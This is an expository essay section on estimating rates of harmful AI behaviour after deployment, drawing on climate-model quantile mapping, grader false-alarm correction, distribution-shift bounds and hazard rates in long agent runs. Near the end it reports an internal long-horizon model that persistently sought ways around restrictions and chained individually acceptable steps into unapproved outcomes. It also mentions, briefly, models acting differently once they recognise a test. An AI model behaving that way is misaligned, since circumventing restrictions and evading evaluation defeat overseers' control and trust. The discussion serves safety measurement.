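### A false change in Scandinavian rainfall

Berg, Bosshard and colleagues (2024) showed in *Robust handling of extremes in quantile mapping* that this separate rule can fail outside the calibration period. They corrected daily rainfall over Scandinavia in 67 climate simulations, using 1971–2000 for calibration, and looked at the wettest day of each year. Within those thirty years, the corrected annual maxima were close to the observed ones. Before 1971 and after 2000, the correction had almost no visible effect, so the corrected series jumped at both ends of the calibration period.

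Comparing the future with 1971–2000 would therefore have exaggerated the increase in annual maxima by almost 3 mm a day, about twice the increase that the uncorrected simulations showed by mid-century.

Berg and colleagues traced the jump to the two rules. The fitted curve covers every day in the calibration period because it extends to the largest simulated value from that period. Other years regularly contain larger values, which fall beyond the end of the curve. Each curve used 31 days from each of 30 years, or 930 values, so even in an unchanged climate a new day has a 1 in 931 chance of exceeding them all. This is roughly one day every two and a half years at each location, and it will often be the wettest day of its year. Annual maxima outside the calibration period were therefore effectively corrected by a different method, and the good fit inside the period was no evidence of how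 well that method worked.

Berg and colleagues could see the jump only because they averaged over many simulations and a large area. At a single location, the noise in annual maxima would have hidden it.

They first tried fitting the straight line for the top 5% of values with the Theil–Sen method, which takes the median of the slopes between all pairs of points and is therefore insensitive to outliers. The jump remained. They then left the largest values out of the calibration, so that the software had to extrapolate within the calibration period too. One version left out the top 1% and fitted the line to the 94th to 99th percentiles, and another left out the top 5% and fitted it to the 90th to 95th. After this change, the correction of annual maxima worked about equally well in all periods.

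Withholding the top 5% of the data made the corrected yearly totals too low, because heavy rain contributes a lot to them. It also weakened the upward trend in rainfall. Withholding only the top 1% kept the totals closer to the observations and worked about as well for the maxima, but it still affected the trend in the maxima. A developer who fitted a calibration mainly to get rare failures right could similarly end up with worse estimates of common ones.

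### Carrying over the change

*Quantile delta mapping* drops the assumption that a given simulated value always needs the same correction. It finds the rank $\tau$ of the new value among the simulated values of its own future period, and then multiplies the observed value at that rank by the simulated change at that rank:

$$\tilde x = F_{o,h}^{-1}(\tau)\times\frac{x}{F_{m,h}^{-1}(\tau)}, \qquad \tau = F_{m,p}(x)$$

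Here $F_{m,p}$ is the distribution of simulated values in the projected period. For temperatures, one adds the change instead of multiplying by it.

In the earlier example, the 99% quantile was 30 mm in the simulation and 40 mm in the observations. If the simulated quantile rises by 20% to 36 mm, quantile delta mapping also raises the observed quantile by 20%, to 48 mm. Ordinary quantile mapping looks up 36 mm in the old simulated distribution. If 36 mm was the 99.6% quantile there, and the observed 99.6% quantile was 55 mm, the result is 55 mm, an increase of 38%. Quantile delta mapping preserves the simulated change, which is an improvement only if that change is accurate.

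There are no observations from 2090 to check this against, but a simulation can stand in for them. *Should We Use Quantile-Mapping-Based Methods in a Climate Change Context?* (2025) treats a detailed European simulation as the real climate and a coarser version of the same simulation as the model to be corrected. The study fits each method on 1981–2010 and compares its results with the detailed simulation for 2071–2100.

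In the calibration period, quantile mapping did about as well as CDF-t, which estimates the future local distribution and then maps onto it. In 2071–2100, quantile mapping put the 98% quantile of October temperature about 2.5 °C too low, while CDF-t's error was close to zero. Quantile mapping's error in the mean temperature was only about 0.2 °C, so checking only the mean would have missed almost all of the problem. At the end of the century, quantile mapping was among the best methods for the 98% quantile of rainfall, but it undercounted days with more than 20 mm of rain by about half a day a year, while CDF-t had almost no such error.

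The test is easier than correcting a real climate model, because the coarse version differs from the "truth" only in resolution, whereas real models have other errors too. It is also unclear which correction is best in general. Switanek and colleagues favour their own method, as do Holthuijzen and colleagues. Aedo-Quililongo and colleagues find two methods most reliable, one of which Chadwick had helped to develop. Several groups have independently found that ordinary quantile mapping fails under strong change, and I would give that finding more weight than any of these rankings.

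### OpenAI's line through three releases

Williams and colleagues had much less data for the line that served as a baseline for their own method, deployment simulation. For each type of disallowed content, they fitted

$$\log q = \alpha \log x + \beta$$

to just three earlier releases, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, where $x$ is the failure rate on difficult prompts and $q$ is the rate in real use.

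For seven of the nine types, the predicted rate for GPT-5.4 was within about a factor of two of the observed rate. The predictions for the other two were far too low. For non-violent wrongdoing, meaning help with illegal acts that involve no direct violence, the line predicted 0.7 per 100,000 turns and the observed rate was 11.4. For extremism, it predicted 0.1 and the observed rate was 4.6. GPT-5.4's failure rate on the difficult prompts was 0.0% for both types.

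The published rates for non-violent wrongdoing are enough to see what happened:

| Model | Failures on difficult prompts | Rate in real use, per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.4% | 31.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.3% | 23.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.7% | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 11.4 |

The best line through the first three rows has a slope of about 0.8. The prediction of 0.7 implies that GPT-5.4's test rate after Jeffreys smoothing was about 0.16%, which corresponds to no failures in roughly 300 prompts. That is about 50 times lower than any test rate used to fit the line, whereas the three fitted rates differ by little more than a factor of two.

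Three points can't support an extrapolation of that length. A line has two unknowns, which leaves one point to show how far the data scatter around it. With the usual assumption of normally distributed errors, the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from about −10 to 12. Dropping one release at a time shows the same thing more concretely:

| Releases used for the line | Slope | Prediction for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 turns |
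|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 | 2.2 | 0.003 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | −0.8 | 800 |

The slope was negative because GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on the difficult prompts but better in real use. For sexual content, the slope was negative even with all three releases. GPT-5.4 failed more of those prompts than GPT-5.2 had, so the line predicted that the rate in real use would fall from 88.7 to 53.9 per 100,000, but it rose to 110.2.

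The data for extremism contain even less information. None of the three earlier tests had any failures, so each smoothed rate is $0.5/(n+1)$, which depends only on the number of prompts $n$. If that number had been the same each time, every slope would have fitted equally well. The prediction for another test of the same size with no failures would then have been the geometric mean of the three rates in real use, about 0.5 per 100,000. The published prediction is lower, at 0.1 per 100,000, so presumably the tests differed in size and those differences determined the slope of the fitted line.

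The relation between test results and real use may also have changed. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, failures on the difficult prompts for non-violent wrongdoing disappeared, while the rate in real use fell by only 14%. The prompts came from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, and a developer's fixes probably help most with known failures like these. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would match GPT-5.2's rate of 13.2 per 100,000 would have given a much better forecast than the fitted line.

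One could get more from the same data by assuming that all types share a slope and differ only in level. The eight types with some test failures then give a common slope of about 0.2, and the prediction for non-violent wrongdoing becomes about 8 per 100,000, close to the observed 11.4. But such a fix is easy to find once one knows the answer, and different kinds of harm may not share a slope. Williams and colleagues' version of the baseline also involved hindsight, because they found and corrected an error in it after seeing the outcomes. The correction made the baseline stronger.

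They also had to recompute GPT-5's test rates, because the grader had changed since OpenAI first published them. Using the original rates with the line would have made the change in the grader look like a change in the model.

### When the grader's false alarms change

A grader is a calibrated instrument too, and its calibration can go out of date. Pinterest's correction for a grader's mistakes comes from splitting the flagged replies into harmful ones that the grader caught and harmless ones that it flagged by mistake. With a true rate $r$, a sensitivity $s$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, the measured rate is

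$$r_{\text{measured}} = s\,r + f\,(1-r)$$

Collecting the terms in $r$ gives $r_{\text{measured}} - f = r\,(s-f)$, and dividing by $s - f$ gives the corrected rate. If $f$ has changed by $\Delta f$ since the developer measured it, the corrected rate is wrong by almost exactly

$$\frac{\Delta f}{s-f}$$

This error does not shrink when the true rate is low. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the grader's sensitivity is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 0.10%. The grader flags 109 of every 100,000 replies, only nine of them harmful, and the correction recovers the true rate of 10 per 100,000. If the false-alarm rate then rises to 0.12%, the grader flags 129, and the old correction gives 32 per 100,000, 3.2 times the true rate. Over 10 million interactions, the developer would report about 3,200 harmful events instead of 1,000. If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.09%, the corrected rate would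 be slightly below zero.

A change in sensitivity causes less error. If sensitivity dropped from 90% to 70%, the corrected rate would be 22% below the true rate, whatever that was.

A rise in the false-alarm rate from 0.10% to 0.12% is hard to notice, because people would have to check more than 100,000 harmless replies to measure the rate precisely enough. Checking flagged replies takes much less work. Of 1,000 flagged replies, about 70 would be harmful after the change. Multiplying the measured rate by this 7% and dividing by the sensitivity gives the true rate to within about 12%, without any assumption about false alarms. This method still needs a separate estimate of the sensitivity.

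Williams and colleagues report their graders' raw output, without such a correction. Comparing a forecast with an observed rate from the same grader removes some of the error, but it can also hide a real change. For example, a grader might catch every harmful reply but also wrongly flag 10 harmless ones per 100,000 replies. If the true rate then triples from 1 to 3 per 100,000, the measured rate rises only from 11 to 13, and a forecast of no change would appear to be off by a factor of 1.2 rather than 3.

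### Recalibration on a running platform

Online platforms can repeat the calibration while they operate. Xu, Paek and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing*, describe how Pinterest estimates what share of views goes to a given category of content, such as AI-generated images. A cheap model scores every item, and Xu and colleagues divide the scores into ten ranges, or buckets. A language model then labels a sample, which gives the share $P_b$ of views in each bucket $b$ that belong to the category. For any group of users, the estimate is

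$$\hat P = \sum_b c_b\,P_b$$

where $c_b$ is the share of the group's views that fall in bucket $b$. The $c_b$ come from the logs at almost no cost. Pinterest repeats the labelling periodically, and the daily calculation uses the latest values of $P_b$.

The tail again has little data. In a sample drawn in proportion to views, about 80% of the items fell in the lowest bucket and only about 2% in each higher bucket, so 10,000 labels would include fewer than 200 from each of the higher buckets. Sampling in proportion to views times score raised every bucket's share to at least 7%.

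Xu and colleagues compared this estimate with direct labelling in an experiment that removed items with scores of 0.7 or more for one category. Direct labelling showed a fall of 0.70 percentage points, from 3.61% to 2.91% of views, while the calibrated scores showed a fall of 1.03 points. For a second category, the fall was 0.31 points by direct labelling and 0.49 by the scores. The published figures are altered for confidentiality, so the exact ratios between the two estimates mean little. Xu and colleagues consider the two methods closely aligned, but there is a plausible reason for the scores to overstate the fall.

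The calibration assumes that $P_b$ stays the same when the filter changes what people see. Suppose that 90% of views are in a low-score bucket where 1% belong to the category, and 10% are in a high-score bucket where 30% do, for a total of 3.9%. If a filter halves the share of views in the high-score bucket, the formula gives a new total of 2.45%. But if the replacement items are similar to the removed ones and only have lower scores, the share of low-score views that belong to the category might rise to 1.5%. The true total would then be 2.9%, and the formula would overstate the fall by about half. A developer who trained a model to score well on a classifier, and then used the same classifier to estimate harm, would run the same risk.

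In an experiment that only changed the look of a menu icon, both methods correctly found no significant effect. Errors in $P_b$ matter less for such comparisons because they affect both groups similarly.

Frequent relabelling limits how long an outdated mapping can distort estimates. But it requires current traffic to label, which a developer does not have for an unreleased model.

### Checking a calibration in the tail

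The most obvious check is to fit the mapping on one period and test it on another. This was possible for OpenAI's line before GPT-5.4 existed. A line through GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 would have predicted about 42 cases of non-violent wrongdoing per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2, which had 13.2. The prediction for the next release would have been about three times too high, which is a good reason not to extrapolate 50 times further.

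The held-out period has to differ from the calibration period in the way the future will. Holthuijzen and colleagues divided their data into five parts and tested the mapping on each part after fitting it to the other four. They found that a constant correction for the largest values overfits less than full quantile mapping. Since all five parts came from 1976–2005, the test could not show how either method would perform in a different climate.

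A poor result on a held-out period can also be hard to interpret. When Switanek and colleagues calibrated on 1951–1980 and tested on 1981–2010, quantile mapping seemed to work well in some parts of Europe and badly in others. Most of the difference came from how well the climate model had simulated the warming between the two periods. The equivalent for AI would be test prompts that don't pick up a real change in the model. This would make the forecast as wrong as a bad mapping would, but improving the mapping would not help.

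Testers can check the extrapolation directly by setting aside the cases with the highest proxy scores, fitting the mapping to the rest, and comparing its predictions for the withheld cases with what was observed. This uses Berg and colleagues' remedy as a test. It would reveal a mapping that fits well only because the largest values were included when it was fitted.

The score also has to be sensitive to the tail. In *A calibration method for projecting future extremes via a linear mapping*, Lee, Cooley and colleagues compared simulated and measured flows of a river in Colorado. The typical error was 4.64 over all days and 13.85 for flows above the 95% quantile. Some of that increase is natural because larger flows leave room for larger errors, so they also used a measure that is 1 for a perfect simulation and 0 for one no better than always giving the observed mean. This measure was −0.01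 for all days and −0.52 for the extremes.

For rates, the usual likelihood score gives most weight to common behaviours. If the observed rate is $q$ and the forecast is $p$, both small, the average penalty for the error is about

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} - q + p$$

With rates per 100,000, the likelihood score gives OpenAI's line a penalty of about 21 for non-violent wrongdoing, where the line was too low by a factor of 16. The penalty is about 23 for sexual content, where it was too low by a factor of two. Similar penalties are appropriate if every event counts equally. A developer concerned about rare and serious harms should also look at the multiplicative error for each type.

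Scoring only the cases that turned out to be extreme rewards a forecaster who always predicts disaster. It is safer to compare the number of held-out cases the mapping puts above a level with the number that are actually above it. For the regression with a correlation of 0.8 and 10,000 held-out conversations, a level that 1% of conversations exceed would give about 100 real cases against 18 predicted, an obvious failure. At 0.1%, there would be about ten against 0.6, which is still clear. At 0.01%, the expected number of real cases is one, and more than a third of the time there would be none. At 0.001%, there is a 90% chance that the held-out conversations contain no such case, and a good mapping would then look the same as a very bad one.

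## How changes over time distort the estimated rate

Held-out data come from before the release, and the rate can change afterwards. Only some of these changes are detectable in a short window.

### Five kinds of change

In a *trend*, the rate rises or falls steadily, for example because users give the model longer and longer tasks. Testers can in principle measure the trend, because the window contains a small part of it.

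*Seasonal variation* is change that repeats on a regular cycle, such as the weekly pattern in ChatGPT's traffic and the yearly one that school terms probably produce. A 14-day window contains every weekday twice, so the weekly pattern averages out. But in a ten-day window that starts on a Saturday, 40% of the days fall on a weekend, compared with 29% in a normal week. A window of a few weeks is too short to average out a yearly pattern, but a developer with last year's traffic data can correct for it.

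A *sudden change*, such as the release of a new tool, may give no sign beforehand. If the change is equally likely to happen on any day of a 14-day window or the 180 days after it, the chance that it happens during the window is only 7%.

*Adaptation by users* can make a negligible failure much more common. Suppose one interaction in 10 million contains a wording that gets a harmful reply 20% of the time. If someone posts the wording on a forum and it then appears in one interaction in 10,000, it produces two harmful replies per 100,000 interactions. This is worse than a random change of the same size because attackers look for inputs on which the model fails. Ordinary users may lower the rate by no longer giving the model tasks it got wrong.

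*Fixes that follow an observed failure* should lower the rate, but the size of the reduction is hard to measure. Suppose harmful events occur at a constant average of two a week, and the developer changes the safeguards after any week with at least five. Such weeks make up about 5% of all weeks and have 5.4 events on average. The following week will average two even if the change has no effect, so the change will seem to have worked. Forecasts are also affected. If a high forecast prompts a fix that works, the forecast will turn out too high, even if it would have been right without the fix.

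A change in the grader can imitate any of these, and so can a model that behaves differently once it recognises a test.

Several changes often happen together. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, retested models that use magnetic field readings to locate a smartphone in a mine. The models had not changed in 34 months, but the new recordings came from a newer phone and a person absent from the training data. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the effects of the new phone and new person would have looked like effects of time. In the original recordings, a random split into training and test data had overstated performance by 0.14 compared with a test on a new device, and by 0.41 compared with a test on a new person.

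### How far a shift in use can move the rate

A change in a tiny part of the traffic can dominate a low rate. Suppose the tested rate is 1 per 100,000, and after release 0.1% of traffic is a new use that fails 5% of the time. The new rate is

$$0.999 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} + 0.001 \times 0.05 \approx \frac{6}{100{,}000}$$

Over 10 million interactions, the developer expected 100 harmful events and gets 600.

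Testers who can't predict the new uses can still ask how bad things could get if the mix of inputs changes by a limited amount. Let $T(x)$ be the share of input $x$ in testing, $D(x)$ its share in deployment and $p(x)$ its elicitation probability, which for now stays the same. The difference between the two rates is

$$r_D - r_T = \sum_x \big(D(x)-T(x)\big)\,p(x)$$

The simplest bound uses the *total variation* $V$, the share of traffic that has moved from some inputs to others. The sum is largest if $p(x)$ is 1 for every input that became more common and 0 for every other input. It then equals $V$, so

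$$r_D \le r_T + V$$

A tighter bound uses the *chi-squared divergence*, which squares each change and divides it by the input's share in testing:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_x \frac{\big(D(x)-T(x)\big)^2}{T(x)}$$

The changes in share add up to zero, so subtracting the constant $r_T$ from every $p(x)$ does not alter the difference in rates:

$$r_D - r_T = \sum_x T(x)\left(\frac{D(x)}{T(x)}-1\right)\big(p(x)-r_T\big)$$

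By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of $\chi^2$ times the variance of $p(x)$ across the tested inputs. That variance is at most $r_T(1-r_T)$, which gives

$$r_D \le r_T + \sqrt{\chi^2\, r_T(1-r_T)}$$

The third bound assumes that no input becomes more than $M$ times as common. Each term of the sum for $r_D$ is then at most $M$ times the corresponding term for $r_T$, so

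$$r_D \le M\,r_T$$

Suppose that coding makes up half of the tested interactions and 55% of the deployed ones, while the mix within coding and within everything else stays the same. For a tested rate of one in a million, the three bounds are very different:

| Measure of the shift | Value for this shift | Highest possible deployment rate, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.05 | 50,001 |
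| Chi-squared divergence | 0.01 | 101 |
| Maximum ratio | 1.1 | 1.1 |

All three are correct, but they use different amounts of information. For the total variation bound, testers only need to know what share of traffic has moved, and the bound holds even for entirely new inputs. However, it is of little use unless that share is about as small as the rate itself. In the example of the new use, it allows a rate as high as 101 per 100,000, when the actual rate is 6.

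To use the chi-squared bound, testers need to know how much each input's share has changed relative to its share in testing. A divergence of only 0.01 allows about 100 harmful events per million interactions where testing found one. Over 10 million interactions, that is roughly 1,000 events instead of 10. This worst case can occur if some inputs always fail and become 101 times as common, while everything else hardly changes.

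The maximum ratio gives the most reassuring bound but requires the most knowledge, because it must hold for every input. An input that could not occur in testing but can occur later makes both the ratio and the chi-squared divergence infinite.

Developers would probably measure these quantities by sorting their traffic into categories, which can understate the shift but never overstate it. The wording from the forum might belong to a category whose total share stays constant, which would hide the change. If the wording is counted separately, its rise from one in 10 million to one in 10,000 gives a maximum ratio of 1,000 and a chi-squared divergence of about 0.1, although only 0.01% of the traffic has moved.

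The effect of a change in use also depends on how the risk is spread across inputs. If every input has the same one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, the variance of $p(x)$ is zero and changing the mix of inputs can't alter the rate. If all the risk comes from one input in 10,000, and these inputs fail 1% of the time, the overall rate is the same, but a divergence of 0.01 allows it to rise to at most 11 events per million. A model whose failures are concentrated in a few inputs is therefore more exposed to changes in use than a model with the same rate spread evenly. If the model's behaviour may change as well, testers have to apply the bounds to combinations of input and outcome. The variance is then always $r_T(1-r_T)$, so they can't rely on an even spread to limit the change in the rate.

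*Distributionally robust extreme-value analysis* applies the same idea to a fitted tail. Testers choose a maximum divergence from the fitted distribution and report the worst tail among all distributions within that limit. If the fitted distribution puts a share $S$ of queries above some level, a divergence of $\chi^2$ allows that share to rise to about $S + \sqrt{\chi^2 S}$. Far out in the tail, the square-root term dominates, which doubles the shape parameter $\xi$ of a power-law tail.

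For example, if one query in 1,000 exceeds the threshold and the tail is exponential, the one-in-a-million level is 6.9 scale units above the threshold, as in the earlier table of tail shapes. To ensure that at most one query in a million exceeds the level under every distribution within a divergence of 0.01, testers have to use the level that the fitted tail exceeds once in 10 billion queries, which is 16 units above the threshold. The distance grows from 15 units to 121 with $\xi = 0.2$, but only from 3.7 to 4.8 with $\xi = -0.2$.

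Allowing for some divergence from the tested distribution protects against a tail heavier than the tested one, which an ordinary confidence interval doesn't do. The testers have to choose the divergence, and they can't estimate it from the few extreme values they have.

### A trend that doubles the rate every month

Bounds of this kind ignore the order of events, but a trend has a direction that testers could extend into the future. Suppose the rate doubles every 30 days, so that on day $t$ it is $r_0\,2^{t/30}$. The average between days $a$ and $b$ is

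$$\frac{30\,r_0}{(b-a)\ln 2}\left(2^{b/30}-2^{a/30}\right)$$

The rate of harmful behaviour averages $1.18\,r_0$ over a 14-day window and $20.9\,r_0$ over the next 180 days, so the deployment rate is about 18 times the measured one. If the testers measured 1 per 100,000 and 10 million interactions are spread evenly over the 180 days, the forecast is 100 harmful events and the actual number is about 1,800. The error is smaller at first, with the rate averaging only 1.7 times the measured value in the first 30 days. About half the events happen in the last 30 days.

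The obvious check is to compare the two halves of the window. The rate in the second week is $2^{7/30}$, or 1.18, times the rate in the first, so 54% of the events should fall in the second week instead of 50%. To detect a share of $q$ instead of one half, with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of events has to be

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{q(1-q)}}{q-0.5}\right)^2$$

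For $q = 0.54035$, that is about 1,200 events. At a rate of 1 per 100,000, the testers would need 120 million interactions in two weeks, twelve times as many as in the entire deployment. A test that uses the exact time of every event still needs about 900 events.

Slower trends do less damage but are much harder to detect:

| Doubling time | Average rate over the next 180 days, relative to the measured rate | Expected events if the window implies 100 | Events in the window for 80% power |
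|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 18 | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| 60 days | 3.6 | 360 | 4,800 |
| 90 days | 2.3 | 230 | 10,800 |

Finding no significant trend in a window is therefore hardly any evidence that there is no trend. Even with 100 events, far more than most tests for serious harm would produce, comparing the two halves of the window would miss the 30-day doubling about seven times in eight.

### The hydrologists' dispute

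Hydrologists have argued for years over whether to build such changes into their forecasts. Engineers design dams and flood defences to last for decades, and traditionally assumed that rivers vary within fixed limits. In *Stationarity is dead*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) declared that climate change had made this assumption obsolete. A lot of money was at stake, since by their figure the world was spending over half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure. Hirsch, whose method for extending river records relies on a stable relation between two gauges, was a co-author.

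Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, replied that stationarity is "immortal". Part of their argument is that a stationary process can, by definition, change a great deal as long as the probabilities that govern it stay the same. They also point out that even a model with a trend leaves a random part that the modeller has to treat as stationary.

Montanari and Koutsoyiannis argue that adding a trend to a model leaves more parameters to estimate from the same data. If the trend is right, the forecasts are less biased but vary more from sample to sample, so an engineer has to check that the reduction in bias outweighs the added variance. They accept a changing-rate model only if a known relationship explains how the probabilities change and also applies to the future, for example one based on records of how much of a river basin has become urban.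 If the projected change is unreliable, the model can increase both the variance and the bias of the forecasts.

Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *Stationarity is undead*, similarly warn that the uncertainty from a more complex model can cancel its benefits. They recommend keeping stationary models for practical design, with uncertainty estimates that allow for persistence. Persistence is the tendency of high or low values to follow one another for long periods, and it can produce convincing trends in a short record. *Risks from dismissing stationarity*, a conference abstract by Koutsoyiannis and Montanari, reports that local trends appear throughout much longer records but do not continue in one direction.

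Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015), in *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"*, conceded that extra parameters add variance. They wanted to estimate the effect of climate change by combining river records with physical theory, climate models and expert opinion, and had never proposed using the records alone. Their main objection was that a trend can be too weak to detect today and still matter over the life of a dam. An engineer who waits for a statistically significant result therefore runs a large risk of ignoring a trend that exists.

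The worked trend partly supports each side. The fixed-rate forecast is too low by a factor of 18. With 100 events in the window, its confidence interval extends only about 20% either side of the estimate, which is far too narrow to cover that error. This is the danger that Milly and colleagues describe.

Fitting a trend to the same 100 events does not solve the problem. Even with the exact time of every event, the standard error of the daily growth rate is about 2.5 percentage points, which is larger than the true growth rate of 2.3% a day. If the estimated growth rate were exactly right, the 95% interval for the average rate over the next 180 days would still run from 0.2 times to nearly 50,000 times the measured rate. If the true rate were constant, chance alone would make the forecast at least 22 times too high in about one window in six. Serinaldi and Kilsby's warning applies here. With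 1,200 events the interval is still wide, from about 3 to 150 times the measured rate, but the developer would at least know to expect an increase.

Knowing why the rate is changing helps much more than observing more events. Suppose that all the harm comes from users of a new tool, that 10% of users have the tool when the window opens, and that the developer plans to double this share every 30 days. The increase will stop after about 100 days, when everyone has the tool. The average rate over the 180 days after the window is about 6 times the measured rate, and extending the exponential trend would overestimate this average threefold. The planned rollout is the sort of known relationship that Montanari and Koutsoyiannis require. In *Negligent killing of scientific concepts* (2015), the same two hydrologists recommend adjusting past data to the expected future conditions and then treating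 them as stationary. A developer would do this by calculating the harm rate per user of the tool and multiplying it by the planned number of users.

If the cause is unknown, Montanari and Koutsoyiannis would keep the rate fixed and widen the uncertainty to cover unpredictable changes. Suppose the rates of earlier models had fluctuated with a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of two. The 95% interval would then extend by a factor of about 3.9 in each direction, from 26 to 390 events, and the actual count of 1,800 would still be far above it. Past variation is a good guide only if it included changes like the coming one. Milly and colleagues add that assuming more uncertainty for the future than for the past is itself a form of nonstationarity, so this part of the dispute seems to be mostly about terminology.

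The two sides agree that a short record can't identify a trend by itself, but disagree about what to assume in the meantime. For a developer with two weeks of data, it seems best to calculate the forecast under several plausible growth rates, as in the table above, rather than fit a trend. Milly and colleagues mention a similar use of climate projections, in which planners look for failures they should avoid regardless of how likely each scenario is.

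### Failures late in a long agent run

Rates can also change within a single run. If an agent works for 100 hours, a test of its first hour covers only 1% of the run. Survival analysis describes this with the *hazard*, the chance of failure in the next short interval given that the run has gone well so far. In the commonly used Weibull model, the probability of no failure by time $t$ is

$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t^k}$$

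The scale $\lambda$ sets the overall level of risk. At a shape of $k = 1$ the hazard is constant, above 1 it rises during the run, and below 1 it falls. Suppose that 0.1% of runs fail in the first hour:

| Shape $k$ | Hazard | Failure within 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls | 1% |
| 1 | constant | 9.5% |
| 1.5 | rises | 63% |

A count of failures in one-hour tests does not show which row applies. The times of the failures give some information, but 10,000 one-hour runs would produce only about ten failures. If the estimated shape were 1, its 95% interval would run from about 0.5 to 1.7, so the chance of failure within 100 hours could be anywhere from 1% to 93%. This range also assumes that the same curve holds for the other 99 hours.

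Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the hazard is roughly constant, meaning that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. He used results from METR, where Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) compared agents' success on tasks that take people different lengths of time, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. In Ord's model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, and each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. One possible reason is that long tasks consist of many steps, and failing any step fails the whole task.

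If the hazard is constant, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5$, or 32%, of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough to 32% given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% lengths were a quarter to a sixth of the 50% lengths across models. In a Weibull model, those ratios correspond to shape parameters of about 0.8 and 0.6, which would mean that the hazard falls as a task goes on.

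Ord (2026), in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, changed his mind after a new analysis fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. The shape parameter was below 1 for every model, which means the hazard falls as a task goes on. It was typically around 0.6 for models and about 0.37 for humans. The choice of curve matters most for high reliability. With a half-life of one hour, a constant hazard gives 99% success on tasks of 52 seconds, whereas a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 gives 99% success only on tasks of about 3 seconds. METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but its task lengths for 99% success were about 20 times as long as the Weibull's. Ord concluded that these lengths are "deeply uncertain".

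The hazard may also only appear to fall because the estimate averages over tasks that differ in difficulty per minute, as Ord noted in 2025. Suppose half of all tasks have a 50% chance of failure in every hour, and the other half a 1% chance. In the first hour, 25.5% of runs fail. By the eleventh hour, nearly all the surviving runs are on easy tasks, so only about 1% of them fail in that hour, although the hazard has not changed for any task.

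Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any Weibull success curve with a shape below 1 could come from tasks whose hazards are all constant, or even all rising, if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. The same is true of METR's curve when it is similarly flat. Testing more tasks would not show which explanation is correct, because even a perfectly measured curve fits all of them.

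Repeated runs of the same task help show whether the hazard changes during a run. If the hazard is constant, the chance that two independent one-hour runs both succeed equals the chance that one two-hour run succeeds. If the hazard rises during each run, the two one-hour runs are more likely to both succeed, and they match a single run shorter than two hours. For a hazard with shape $k$, two runs match a single run $2^{1/k}$ times as long as each of them, which is 1.4 times for a shape of 2 and four times for a shape of 0.5. Differences in difficulty between tasks don't affect this comparison, as long as they are similar for short and long tasks.

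Zhao applied this to two public releases of METR's data, with about 42,000 and 24,000 runs. None of the main analyses found a clear sign of a falling hazard. In the older release, the intervals indicated a rising hazard for all five of the most capable models, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. Zhao separated the batches because shared technical problems make runs in the same batch succeed or fail together, which looks like a rising hazard. In the newer release, five models allowed the same comparison, and the intervals indicated a rising hazard for three of them. But on tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people, they did not indicate a rising hazard for any of the ten most capable models.

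The result also assumes that a long task is just a short one that continues for longer. If long tasks are instead disproportionately hard for agents, the data would look the same even if the hazard never rose within a task. Zhao therefore suggests running agents on the same task cut off at several lengths. The preprint is new, and AI assistants did much of the derivation, though Zhao reports checking the proofs. On balance, the case for a falling hazard is weak, and whether the hazard rises is unsettled.

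All of this concerns failure to finish a task, and harm may follow a quite different pattern. An agent can do harm while finishing its task, and an agent that gives up early has less time to do harm.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how this can happen with an internal model built to work on its own for long periods. During limited use inside the company, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. Some sequences of actions led to outcomes that nobody would have approved, although each step looked acceptable by itself. OpenAI also found that its models retained instructions less well in long runs.

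Forgotten instructions would make the hazard rise during a run, and persistence would at least give the model more opportunities for harm. OpenAI published no failure rates by hour, so we can't tell from its post how steep any rise is. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned the observed failures into new evaluations, trained the model to remember instructions better, and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it. Any rate measured before OpenAI paused access therefore applies to a different system.

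Testers can measure the hazard directly by recording when the first harmful action occurs in each run. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this approach for a different event, an agent's decision to end an episode by making a claim. The agent can make a claim at any of 20 steps, and a logistic regression estimates the probability at each step for agents that have not yet done so. Runs that reach step 20 without a claim count as *censored*, meaning that the event might have occurred later. Treating such runs as permanently safe would understate the risk of longer ones.

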